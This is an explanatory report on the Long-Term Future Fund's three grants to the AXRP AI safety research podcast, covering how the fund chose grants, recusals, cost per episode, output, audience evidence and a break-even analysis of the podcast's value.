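# Long-Term Future Fund grants to the AXRP podcast

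## The podcast and the fund

On the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), the computer scientist Daniel Filan interviews researchers at length about their work on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that made mostly small grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, paid for part of the series through at least three grants totaling about $74,000.

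"X-risk" is short for existential risk. On the podcast's website, Filan describes an existential catastrophe as "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential". Human extinction would count, as would a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs. Much of the research on preventing such a catastrophe concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Other work deals with law, security and the politics of AI.

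### The interviews

An AXRP episode usually has one guest, occasionally two from the same team, and covers one subject, which may be a single paper or a longer research programme. Filan asks what the work is, why the researcher took it up and how it might make an existential catastrophe less likely. Like a newsletter or a course, AXRP is a secondary resource that explains and discusses research that has mostly appeared elsewhere. It also lets listeners hear a researcher defend a piece of work at length against questions from someone trained in the same field.

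The first three episodes kept close to the single-paper plan. Adam Gleave discussed adversarial policies, in which one AI player beats another by acting in ways that confuse it. Rohin Shah discussed how a machine might learn what people want when people make systematic mistakes, and Andrew Critch discussed an AI system that has to serve several people with different beliefs. The range of topics has since widened considerably. Guests have talked about suing AI companies over the risks they create, coups that AI might make possible, property rights for AI systems, and Google DeepMind's whole approach to safety. On the show's "About" page, Filan describes it as conversations with researchers about "their papers", while the front page has "their research", which suits the later episodes better.

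The podcast's website has a full transcript of each episode. Amber Dawn Ace has helped with transcription since August 2022. Finan Adamson edited the audio from February 2021, Jack Garrett took over in March 2022, and Kate Brunotts took over in October 2024.

Filan launched the podcast in December 2020 as a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021) records that the first three guests were also CHAI researchers. Filan finished the doctorate in 2024 and has since been a senior research manager at MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, and a risk assessor at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Daniel Filan* now lists him as former staff. AXRP has therefore run alongside a degree or a job for much of its life. This makes a grant's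 counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with the money and what would have happened without it, harder to estimate, because a host with another income may carry on unpaid or may drop the show for lack of time.

### How the fund chose its grants

The Long-Term Future Fund was one of several funds under EA Funds, a donation service that grew out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible with limited money and time. Donors paid into a common pool, and the fund's managers chose the grants. Many donors were individuals, but about 40% of the money had historically come from one large foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), according to a 2023 fundraising post that Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh wrote for the fund.

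In December 2020, the month AXRP launched, the Long-Term Future Fund told prospective donors that it sought to reduce global catastrophic risks, "especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics". It also aimed to promote longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now. Five volunteer managers chose the grants: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. Gleave also appeared that month as AXRP's first guest.

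*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) is the fullest inside account of the fund. When Bergal joined in June 2020, the fund ran three rounds a year, each with roughly 50 applications and about $450,000 in grants. She became chair in February 2021 and replaced the rounds with rolling applications, which anyone could submit for almost anything. Applicants could request from $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more, according to the announcement *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime*. Bergal thought the change gave the fund a chance to support projects that other grantmakers never saw.

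In 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. The number of grants grew both because more people applied and because the fund approved a larger share of applications, about 30% compared with 16% in 2020.

Each application went to a principal investigator, the manager responsible for assessing it, who scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold, which changed with the fund's bank balance. Zhang and Parikh put the threshold at 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 when they wrote. They also acknowledged that scores far from the threshold meant little, since managers mostly tried to judge whether an application would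 pass it and rarely estimated cost-effectiveness itself.

To show donors what extra money would buy, Zhang and Parikh invented typical projects and sorted them by how much the fund would have to raise before it paid for them. One was a $15,000 grant to translate a series of blog posts on AI and the future into Spanish. It was among the projects the fund would support if it raised $5 million over six months, but probably not if it raised $1 million. This is only one invented case, but it suggests that communication work could be close to the margin. A reader of the post asked how the managers evaluated the work of grantees who were neither researchers nor students, and gave AXRP as an example. The question was fair, because the scoring rule is used only to decide whether to fund a project, not to check its results afterwards.

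Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund, on top of their main jobs. By 2023, the "vote" on most applications was in practice one manager's decision, which Bergal checked as chair. She wrote that the culture had gone from "lively epistemic forum" to "solitary grantmaking machine". The median wait for an answer was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but some applicants waited far longer, and the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days.

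Bergal still judged the fund's overall effect to be good, and named AXRP among the grants she thought "great". A former manager who commented on her post was more worried. The commenter argued that managers had so little time for each case that they relied on personal networks and other people's impressions of an applicant, which made known applicants much more likely to get money and promising strangers easier to miss. Filan already had a connection to Gleave through CHAI. The fund's approval is therefore weaker evidence of quality than a disinterested panel's would be, though this doesn't show that the AXRP grants were bad, and managers who know an applicant also know more about the applicant's work.

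The fund's payout reports described a period's grants and gave written reasons for some of them, so that outsiders could judge for themselves. Bergal stopped requiring the reports when applications began to overwhelm the managers, and a public database of grants replaced them. She also dropped the rule that every grant must be public, and 11% of the money the fund recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to undisclosed grants. She defended both decisions as trading openness for more and better grants, but allowed that others could reasonably disagree. Because some grants are undisclosed, a count of the fund's public grants to any one project may be lower than the actual number.

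The LTFF made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds' announcement of the replacement fund. The average grant was a little over $42,000. The known payments to AXRP make up about 0.2% of the total.

### The closure in August 2026

Two posts announced the end of the LTFF and the start of its successor. Both went up on 11 August 2026 at 8:58 UTC, according to the listing on the *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) page of the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The LTFF's old page now carries only a notice, EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, and the fund no longer accepts applications or donations.

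Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, gave the reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026), but warned that the other managers might not agree with all of them. Few other funders made grants for AI safety in 2017, but by 2026 several ran large programmes for technical research, policy and people changing careers. Bergal had hoped for such growth three years earlier, partly because it would ease the load on the fund.

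Parikh's more personal reasons begin with what makes a good grantmaker. Parikh doubted that the main shortage was time to assess applications, although many people in AI safety expected a flood of donations from employees of AI companies and were calling for more assessors. Parikh thought the field had a greater need for people who notice important ideas that others have overlooked, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to become one because it leaves little contact with research or with running an organisation. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Habryka, for example, had just started a new funding platform.

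The last reason was legal and institutional. EA Funds was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity. Some of the grants Parikh most wanted to make were awkward for CEA because they would go to individuals or for-profit companies, or fund work close to policy advocacy. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time and exposed CEA to risk, and Parikh had begun to shape decisions around what CEA could easily handle. Parikh called CEA's caution reasonable but no longer wanted to work under it.

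EA Funds could have kept the fund's name and hired new managers. Parikh argued against this, saying that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team should not inherit a reputation it had not earned.

About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside three-quarters of it, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and gave the other $0.9 million or so to the new fund as a seed grant. Most of the $2.8 million was to go through Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, put the LTFF's contribution to the first round at about $2 million, which would leave about $0.8 million for the LTFF to grant by its usual process.

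Lightcone Commons brings together funders and evaluators, people with a record of good judgement about projects. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how closely, or picks projects directly. If two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one is willing to bring a project's total funding to $100,000 and the other to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 this way and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, and Lightcone Commons has since announced that it has settled those grants.

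Habryka was a manager of the fund sending the money and the head of the organisation receiving it. Lightcone agreed to waive its usual fees, 3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators, to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader replied that fees were the smaller part of the problem, because in such a small field the people allocating the money would often be friends or former colleagues of the recipients. The reader thought this was acceptable as long as everyone admitted it. The LTFF had faced the same difficulty for years, and moving the money to a new platform did not remove it.

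The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes the opposite view from Parikh on staffing. Lowe Lundin runs it full-time and was hiring a full-time colleague at the launch. EA Funds credits a similar change for the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund. Bergal's complaints about part-time managers lend this approach some support, at least on speed. The new fund has no record yet to show whether full-time staff also choose better grants. Giving What We Can, an organisation that advises donors, has not yet evaluated the new fund, which its *Effective Altruism Funds* page describes as a successor with a similar remit and a different team. Lundin has promised quarterly reports with written reasons for a selection of grants, which would restore part of what the LTFF gave up.

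Most of the new fund's money will go to technical AI safety, AI governance, and supporting work such as forecasting and field-building (bringing people into a field and helping them learn it). It will consider biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. Grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, and go to individuals, new organisations, and existing organisations starting something new. A research podcast in its first months could plausibly qualify as field-building, but one that has run since 2020 and needs money to continue would have a harder case to make.

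## The grants and what they paid for

The LTFF has made three known grants to AXRP, totaling $73,626. The first appears in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a payout report on 27 grants. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on the sixteen months from January 2022, describes the second. The evidence for the third is weaker because its amount, date and number of episodes come from an aggregator that copies EA Funds' grants database.

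| Date | Amount | Purpose | Per episode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | $5,280 | Audio editing, transcription and recording space | Unknown | EA Funds |
| January 2023 | $23,544 | 12 episodes: Filan's time, hosting, editing and transcription | $1,962 | Bergal and colleagues |
| April 2024 | $44,802 | 18 episodes | $2,489 | Aggregator's copy of the EA Funds database |

April 2021 is the payout date for the whole round, while January 2023 is when the fund decided on the second grant. April 2024 could be either a payout date or a decision date.

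*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) doesn't explain the third grant, which is the largest of the three and accounts for 61% of the known money. The grant falls just outside the period the report covers. The fund's published list of awards for that period also includes eleven from April 2024, but not Filan's. The managers may have approved his grant after drawing up the list.

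An undisclosed grant between the first and the second is unlikely, because Bergal's 2023 write-up compared the new grant with "my last grant to AXRP" and then repeated most of the 2021 reasoning word for word. An undisclosed grant after April 2024 is harder to rule out, because the fund kept making grants for another 28 months and let some grantees stay off the public list.

### From expenses to a paid host

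The first grant covered only expenses. Filan, then a doctoral student, did not ask to be paid for the time spent preparing and recording interviews. The podcast had been using an outside editor for about two months when the money arrived.

The $5,280 can't be converted into a cost per episode comparable with the later grants, because Bergal's write-up doesn't give a number of episodes. Even if it did, the result would leave out the host's time, which may well be the show's largest cost, since the host has to understand a guest's research before asking about it.

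The second grant paid for that time, along with hosting, editing and transcription. Bergal did not say how much went to each, so the $1,962 could be mostly Filan's pay or mostly production costs. The third grant comes to 27% more per episode, a much steeper rise than general inflation over the same fifteen months. Filan finished the doctorate in 2024 and may have asked for a higher rate, or the episodes may have become more expensive to make. The third grant may also have covered costs that the second did not. Both figures are budgets based on the number of episodes Filan planned, so the true cost per episode depends on how many came out.

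These prices can be compared with the value Adam Gleave put on a typical junior AI safety researcher's time when assessing a doctoral student's stipend elsewhere in the 2021 report. Gleave would be very glad to buy an extra hour of such a person's work for $50, would still weakly favour it at $100, and would lean against it at $200. At $100 an hour, an episode cost as much as 20 hours of a junior researcher's work under the second grant and about 25 hours under the third. By that standard, the fund paid a fair price if an episode does as much good as roughly three extra days of junior research.

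This test is rough because Gleave wasn't writing about podcasts and said the figures could easily be four times higher or lower depending on the person. The grant amounts also don't count guests' time. Each interview takes a researcher away from other work for at least a few hours, and since many AXRP guests are senior people in a small field, those hours may be worth more than the editing.

### The grants in their rounds

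In the 2021 round, the fund made 27 grants totaling $1,650,795, an average of about $61,000 each. Only two were smaller than Filan's: $3,273 for research on a cautious type of learning agent and $2,491 for writing a paper or blog post. One person received $250,000 for a doctorate. AXRP received 0.3% of the round's money, close to its share of the fund's lifetime giving.

Money was becoming easier to get. The managers expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, at least double the previous year's total. By late 2021, according to EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021), the fund approved 54% of the applications that survived desk rejection, the initial stage in which managers turn down clearly unsuitable ones. That rate was calculated differently from the 16% for 2020, and neither covers the round that included AXRP, so Filan's odds in early 2021 can only be guessed.

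The fund decided on AXRP's second grant in January 2023, so the grant presumably had to meet a higher standard than those made earlier in 2022. The managers had raised the score threshold for funding at the end of 2022 because donors had less money for projects of this kind. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new threshold would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year, assuming that managers scored consistently throughout. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections.

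It was also early enough to miss the worst of the shortage. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, after spending about that much every month in the spring, and the managers had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants above the funding bar. They marked several grants in the report as approved but unpaid, but not AXRP's. If Filan had applied six months later and scored near the bar, the money might have taken much longer to arrive.

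At $23,544 the grant was of quite ordinary size. The managers' table lists thirteen awards from January 2023, and AXRP's is the median. Jérémy Perret received a similar sum that month, $24,800, for AI alignment outreach in France. Other communication projects in the report varied widely in price:

- $5,000 for a guide for interested laypeople to AI safety researchers and their recent work;
- $50,000 for a non-fiction book on the threat from advanced AI;
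- $100,000 for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off.

AXRP was toward the cheaper end of this group, but a dozen technical interviews and a video game are too different for their value to be compared on price alone.

The bar rose several more times in 2023 and peaked around September. By the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their report, new donations had let the managers lower it to roughly its early 2023 level, where they expected it to stay for some months. The second and third AXRP grants therefore probably had to clear about the same bar. Over the eleven months to March 2024, however, the fund accepted 19.3% of applications, or 23.7% excluding desk rejections, about half the earlier rate. The higher bar in the middle of that period must explain part of the fall. One successful applicant, Robert Miles, who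 makes YouTube videos about AI safety, received $121,575 for a year, including a $71,000 stipend and $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. His grant was larger than all the known LTFF money for AXRP.

AXRP's chances of renewal were better than the average acceptance rate suggests. By 2023 Filan was a former grantee seeking funding to continue work the fund's managers had already seen, while many other applicants were students or people changing careers, with little finished work to show. Getting the renewal is therefore weaker evidence of how the podcast compared with its competitors.

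### Recusals

Two of the three regular managers, Gleave and Oliver Habryka, withdrew from the vote and the final discussion on the first grant. Asya Bergal was the only regular manager left to decide on it, along with up to three guest managers (Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Evan Hubinger), who served temporarily and under close supervision. EA Funds published the recusals without reasons. Gleave had been AXRP's first guest and a fellow researcher of Filan's at CHAI, which likely explains Gleave's recusal. EA Funds did not disclose Habryka's tie to Filan in the report.

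Hubinger had also been an AXRP guest, but the note on the grant lists only the other two names. The fund did have a rule on conflicts of interest. In the same round, Hubinger stepped aside from a grant to Adam Shimi, an independent researcher whom Hubinger was mentoring for about an hour a week, and Eth and Gooen stepped aside from a grant to the research group Rethink Priorities. Hubinger seems to have considered regular work with an applicant a conflict of interest and a single interview too minor to count.

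That is a defensible place to draw the line. A guest gains some publicity from an interview, and a little more if the show survives and people keep finding its old episodes, but this stake is small compared with a mentor's interest in a student's income. A sentence disclosing it would still have been easy to add. With so few managers left to vote, each score carried more weight than usual, and the write-up does not indicate whether Hubinger scored the application.

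For the second grant, Bergal and colleagues recorded no recusals, although Habryka was still a manager. As chair, Bergal normally checked the other managers' decisions but assessed AXRP's application personally, so it is unclear whether anyone else checked that decision.

Someone other than Bergal probably assessed the third grant. Bergal had announced a plan to step down as chair by the end of October 2023 and is not one of the nine people who wrote the fund's next report. If another manager assessed the application, the grant would be the first sign of support for AXRP within the fund that did not depend mainly on Bergal's judgement. It would be stronger evidence if the manager's name and reasons were public.

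### Money from elsewhere

On AXRP's support page, Filan names two past funders, the LTFF and Lightspeed Grants. Lightspeed was a 2023 programme whose largest funder was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which was distributing other money from Tallinn at the same time, published the Lightspeed awards in a table beside its own. The table lists $2,200 for the "Filan AI Risk Podcast", $1,200 of it in the first of two instalments. The purpose was still to be announced.

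Only two of the Lightspeed grants in the table are smaller than this $2,200 award, which would have paid for little more than one episode at the rate of the second LTFF grant. The LTFF provided 97% of the known grant money from the two funders.

The two sources were not entirely separate, either. The same table lists $564,000 from Tallinn to the LTFF through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $197,659 through Lightspeed. Two years earlier, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) had reported that the LTFF received $675,000 from Tallinn. Some of Tallinn's money may therefore have reached AXRP by both routes, and both funders could have been affected if he had changed his mind.

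Listeners could have provided a more independent source of income. Filan began asking listeners for money in February 2023, the month after the second LTFF grant. AXRP's *Store, Patreon, Video* announced a merchandise store, a Patreon page for monthly payments and a Ko-fi page for single gifts. In June, Filan gave listeners a week's notice that the store would close. By then, patrons who paid $20 a month could read Filan's preparation notes, and those who paid $50 had what Filan called a "(currently very high) chance" of hearing their names at the end of an episode.

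The joke suggests that few people had signed up for the higher tier. To replace the LTFF's funding, Filan would have needed about 100 patrons at $20, or 40 at $50, assuming one episode a month at the second grant's rate and ignoring Patreon's fees. Filan has not published the income from either page, but an audience for technical interviews of this kind is unlikely to have produced that many subscribers within a few months.

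In the June 2023 announcement on the AXRP site, Filan promised that interviews would always be free and explained that donations also helped to show how many people valued the podcast and how much time to spend on it. The support page adds that donations give funders the same information. A listener who pays $20 a month for a free podcast gives fairly strong evidence of valuing it, though such listeners are bound to be keener, and probably richer, than the rest of the audience. The podcast's front page still lists Patreon and Ko-fi as the two ways to give money.

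## The episodes and their audience

Filan had published 59 interviews by 7 September 2026, when the directory radio.at listed 63 items in the *AXRP* feed, four of them announcements. Nine of the interviews, numbered 38.0 to 38.8, are short. The other 50, including episode 7.5, are full length. Filan has interviewed 57 people, four of them twice.

| Year | Full-length interviews | Short interviews |
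|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 0 |
| 2021 | 10 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6 | 0 |
| 2023 | 8 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 4 |
| 2025 | 7 | 5 |
| 2026, to 7 September | 4 | 0 |

The dates up to January 2026 come from LessWrong's *AXRP* page, which lists the transcripts Filan posts to LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Episodes came out at an uneven pace. None appeared between late November 2023 and 11 April 2024, and then five interviews came out in less than four weeks. There were gaps of about five months before the January 2026 episode and before the August one. Podcast apps describe AXRP as monthly, which is about right as an average.

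The podcast kept covering abstract theory as its subjects widened. In March 2021 Vanessa Kosoy explained infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses about the world are all somewhat wrong. Neel Nanda's episode in February 2023 covered mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing by studying its internal parts. In January 2026 David Rein discussed METR's "time horizons", which rate an AI model by how long skilled people take to do tasks at which it succeeds half the time. A month later Caspar Oesterheld discussed game theory between computer programs that can read each other's source code.

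Filan doesn't try to cover work as soon as it comes out. Rein's episode came out almost ten months after the paper it discusses. Eli Lifland's, on the *AI 2027* scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, appeared in August 2026, after Lifland's group had moved on to a sequel. The delay matters little for Oesterheld's mathematics but more for forecasts, although Filan used the extra time to ask Lifland what had changed since the scenario was published.

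### Making an episode

Before an interview, Filan reads the guest's work and writes preparation notes. The conversation with Lifland took place at FAR Labs, a shared office for people working on AI safety. After the interview, an editor prepares the audio and a transcriber helps turn it into text. Finan Adamson, the first editor, is still the show's audio consultant, according to Filan's *About* page. An artist who works as Hamish Doodles draws a picture for each recent episode.

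The transcripts take work to prepare, with section headings, a time stamp for each long stretch of speech, and square brackets around words added for clarity. The show notes link to the papers under discussion and sometimes correct the conversation. For example, Oesterheld added a note to his episode correcting an answer he gave two hours in.

Filan also puts the interviews on YouTube, and in February 2023 he posted a short animated video of Nanda explaining mechanistic interpretability. Neither of the fund's two write-ups lists video among the costs the grants covered.

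By June 2026 the series had roughly 100 hours of audio, with a median episode length of 1 hour 47 minutes, according to the *AXRP* page at Play Podcasts. The longest recent episode, with the law professor Peter Salib, lasts 3 hours 22 minutes. LessWrong estimates that the short interviews take 9 to 16 minutes each to read, compared with 126 minutes for Paul Christiano's 2021 episode.

### Delivery against the grants

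Filan was to make 12 episodes with the second grant and 18 with the third. The grant descriptions give only these totals, so this report assigns episodes to grants by release order. Of the full-length interviews released after the January 2023 decision, it counts the first 12 toward the second grant and the next 18 toward the third.

By that rule, the second grant covers episodes 19 to 30, the last of which appeared on 1 May 2024. The third covers episodes 31 to 37 and 39 to 49, ending on 18 February 2026. Filan therefore delivered everything promised in a little over three years.

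The next interview, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), had a different backer. In the closing credits, Filan thanks Coefficient Giving and individual patrons for financial support. Bergal was working for that foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, when she wrote up the second grant. The credit appears just after the 30 promised episodes end, which suggests that Filan may have been counting in the same way. It could also be a coincidence, since Lightspeed or patrons may have funded some episodes.

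If the nine short interviews count, Filan had finished the third grant's 18 by 28 March 2025, and the nine full-length episodes between then and February 2026 were extra. The $44,802 would then have paid for 27 interviews at about $1,660 each, a third less than budgeted. If episodes are instead counted strictly by date, only eight of the second grant's 12 were out at the start of April 2024, so the fund renewed its support before Filan had published them all. But three more came out that month and were presumably well under way when the managers made their decision.

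AXRP had ten full-length interviews in 2021, its first full year, when the only known grant covered expenses. From 2023 to 2025, with Filan's time paid for, it averaged nine a year. The pay clearly didn't produce a large increase over 2021, but the comparison is a bit unfair, because a new show can start with the guests who are easiest to get, and output had dropped to six in 2022. The money may have kept Filan from slowing down further.

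### How many people listen

The best available download figures are more than five years old. In the first grant application, Filan reported 200 to 400 downloads per episode as of early March 2021, when the show was about ten weeks old and had four or five episodes. A guide that Bergal consulted placed a podcast with those numbers in the top 10% to 25%. In EA Funds' payout report, she called this a "pretty dubious measure" and thought it too early to tell how well the show would do. She was right to be wary, because if a few hundred downloads beat three-quarters of all podcasts, the ranking mostly reflects how few people listen to the others.

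No newer download or YouTube totals seem to be public. On AXRP's support page, which was still up in August 2026, Filan encourages listeners to send feedback and describes their number as "small enough that your voice can really be informative". Filan had no reason to understate the audience to funders who might read the same page. But the sentence is undated. Filan must have edited the page since 2023, because it lists Lightspeed as a past supporter, but may not have changed that line.

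Individual platforms provide little data on the audience. In early 2026 the *AXRP* page on Apple Podcasts had nine ratings, averaging 4.4 out of 5. Very few listeners rate podcasts, and many use other apps, so the audience could number several hundred or several thousand.

The LessWrong posts are more informative because they cover nearly the whole run. Readers there vote posts up or down, and the median score is 34 points for AXRP interviews from 2021 and 13 for full-length interviews from 2025. More than half of the 56 interviews posted up to January 2026 drew no comments, and only one of the last 13 drew any. Interest on the forum has clearly fallen, but the audience as a whole may not have shrunk. The forum may simply have more posts competing for votes, and people who listen on a phone have little reason to visit the transcript.

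Some episodes did much better than the median. The two with the most points, Daniel Murfet on singular learning theory and Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt on AI control, both date from spring 2024. Kosoy's first interview, on infra-Bayesianism, led Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, to organise a group session to watch and discuss it. Pace's post about the session drew 45 comments, almost four times as many as any of Filan's own posts. A download count would not distinguish someone who spent an evening at such a session from someone whose phone downloaded the episode but never played it, and it would leave out people who only read the transcripts.

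### The survey of alignment resources

In the summer of 2022, Filan ran a survey on 24 AI alignment resources, including books, courses, newsletters and other podcasts, to find out how useful AXRP was. He worried that people would be kinder to AXRP if they knew who was asking, so he had many other people promote the survey, with a good deal of help from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The invitation on LessWrong, *Quick survey on AI alignment resources* (2022), was anonymous and attributed the project to "an external collaborator". It went up on 30 June, when 16 of the 59 interviews were out.

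Respondents ticked each resource they had spent more than 30 minutes on and rated its usefulness from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). They also estimated how likely they were to recommend it to a friend entering the field who had not read widely, and to someone paid to do alignment research. They gave these estimates on a second scale from 0 to 4, where each step represented a band of 20 percentage points.

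Of the 139 people who described themselves, 68 were trying to move into a technical alignment career and 30 were already paid for technical alignment research, though people could put themselves in more than one group. Only 99 sets of ratings were usable, because a fault in the survey ruined the answers of anyone who went back and changed a rating.

Filan reported an average rating and a total, which is the average multiplied by the number of people who had used the resource. Dividing AXRP's total by its average gives the approximate number of people who rated it.

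| Group | AXRP's average usefulness | AXRP's total | Implied number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 59 | 23 |
| Trying to enter technical alignment | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 37 | 14 |
| Spending some time on technical alignment problems | 2.2 ± 0.3 | 20 | 9 |
| Paid for technical alignment research | 2.8 ± 0.3 | 22 | 8 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which measure how far an average might be off by chance in a sample of that size.

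Paid researchers ranked AXRP fourth by total usefulness, just behind Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and ranked conversations with researchers first. By average usefulness, AXRP tied for fourth with Robert Miles's videos. It scored 3.3 on how likely paid researchers were to recommend it to each other, which corresponds to a likelihood of roughly 75%. Only conversations with alignment researchers scored higher, at 3.7.

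On average, newcomers rated AI Safety Camp, where people try out research, and the AGI Safety Fundamentals course as more useful than AXRP. The podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had an average close to AXRP's, but many more newcomers had listened to it, so its total was 95 compared with AXRP's 37. When asked what they would recommend to other newcomers, they gave AXRP 2.4, the course 3.7 and Miles's videos 3.4. Paid researchers gave AXRP 1.9, or about even odds of recommending it to a beginner.

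Filan concluded that AXRP did well with professionals and less well with everyone else, and was a bit disappointed, having hoped it would help people understand unfamiliar research. The usefulness ratings only weakly support that conclusion, since the gap between paid researchers and newcomers is 0.2, well within the margin of error. The recommendations support it much better, because the same small group of professionals rated AXRP 1.4 points higher for their peers than for beginners. An interview that assumes some knowledge of the field can still be useful to newcomers who choose to listen, even if it is a poor first recommendation for them.

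About eight paid researchers are a very small sample for any ranking. If one of them had answered 0 instead of 4, AXRP's average would have dropped by half a point and the show would have fallen out of the top five. The sample was also self-selected, and people who answer a survey about alignment resources probably use more of them than their colleagues do. The organisers reached respondents through circles where AXRP was already known. The 30-minute rule excluded anyone who had tried part of an episode and given up, which matters because episodes often last two hours. Hiding Filan's name addressed only the risk that respondents would rate the show generously out of politeness.

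The results are also old, since 43 of the interviews came out after the invitation. Filan tried again in June 2023 with a short questionnaire for listeners. In AXRP's announcement that year, Filan asked where they were in their careers and how the podcast could serve them better, but does not seem to have published the answers.

The fund made little use of the evidence it had. Filan's application for the second grant included survey data comparing AXRP with other alignment resources, almost certainly from the 2022 survey. In a write-up with colleagues, Bergal acknowledged that she hadn't looked closely at the data because she was already fairly strongly inclined to fund the show.

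## The case for funding research interviews

Bergal was inclined to fund the show mostly because she had listened to it. In her 2021 EA Funds write-up, she said that Filan asked good questions and got researchers to talk about interesting parts of their work. She thought such informal conversations had two advantages over papers and, to a lesser extent, over blog posts.

One reason to fund research interviews is that they can be easier to follow than papers. Bergal found that talks could help her understand research better than the papers did, and gave the example of Jared Kaplan's talk on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, data and computing power. At least one AXRP listener seemed to have had the same experience. This is weak evidence, because Bergal's example was a talk rather than an interview, and one listener is a very small sample. Filan's 2022 survey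 provides slightly better evidence, because it also covered talks by researchers and four research papers or agendas. Across all respondents, each of these averaged 2.5 or less for usefulness, compared with 2.6 for AXRP. That fits Bergal's view, but the gap is so small that it could easily be due to chance.

Conversation can also bring out why researchers took up a problem and how confident they are in their conclusions. In the 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka described what can go wrong otherwise when he explained the fund's grants to Alexander Turner. Turner had proved theorems about when AI systems would tend to seek power. Habryka called the theorems worth having but regretted their very academic presentation, which had led people to read too much into them, and Turner seemed to regret it too. An interviewer can ask how much a theorem proves. This is the better of Bergal's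 two reasons, because a good blog post can also make a difficult idea clear, but few authors volunteer their doubts.

Gleave took no part in the AXRP decision but made a related argument elsewhere in the 2021 report, while praising a literature review by Adam Shimi. The argument was that universities and corporate AI labs give researchers little reason to spend time on distillation, which means explaining and organising existing research. Gleave wasn't sure that such a small field needed much distillation yet, but thought that a bit more would help and that the need would increase as the field grew. The field is now much larger, so the argument is probably stronger than in 2021.

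### Habryka's endorsements

The fund had given the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy $100,000, half of her stipend for two years. Habryka admitted that he had engaged little with her main research programme. He found the work very dense, had met nobody who could explain it simply, and relied largely on references. His most specific praise for AXRP was that he had heard Kosoy's interview was a better way to get started than earlier material.

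Habryka added that the episode had not come out when he assessed the grant. Kosoy has appeared on AXRP twice, in March 2021 and April 2022, and Habryka did not specify which interview he meant. The later one fits the timing better, because the report covers grants from January 2022 onwards. Either way, the story suggests that interviews can help funders judge research they struggle to read, a benefit Bergal did not mention. At the second grant's rate, an episode cost about 2% of what the fund gave Kosoy, so it would only have to improve a few decisions of that size to be worth the money.

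Habryka endorsed AXRP more directly in 2023, when he launched Lightspeed Grants and listed seven past grants that seemed to him particularly good examples of what the new programme wanted to fund. The $23,544 for AXRP came first, ahead of $316,000 for the MATS training programme and $524,000 for the Fund for Alignment Research. The list was meant to show applicants what to propose, so he may have chosen the examples partly for variety. Lightspeed then gave the podcast only $2,200. Its evaluators may have been less keen than Habryka, or may have seen little need for more money while the LTFF was paying for 12 episodes.

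### A break-even example

Neither Bergal nor Habryka put a number on the podcast's value. This report's own calculation uses Gleave's price of $50 for an extra hour of a junior AI safety researcher's time. At that price, a $1,962 episode pays for itself if it saves researchers about 39 hours. With 400 listeners, one in ten would have to save an hour.

| Value of a researcher's hour | Hours an episode must save | Share of 400 listeners who must save an hour | Share of 200 listeners |
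|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 157 | 39% | 78% |
| $50 | 39 | 10% | 20% |
| $100 | 20 | 5% | 10% |
| $200 | 10 | 2.5% | 5% |

The top and bottom rows apply the fourfold margin that Gleave allowed in either direction. At the third grant's rate, all the hour and listener figures rise by 27%.

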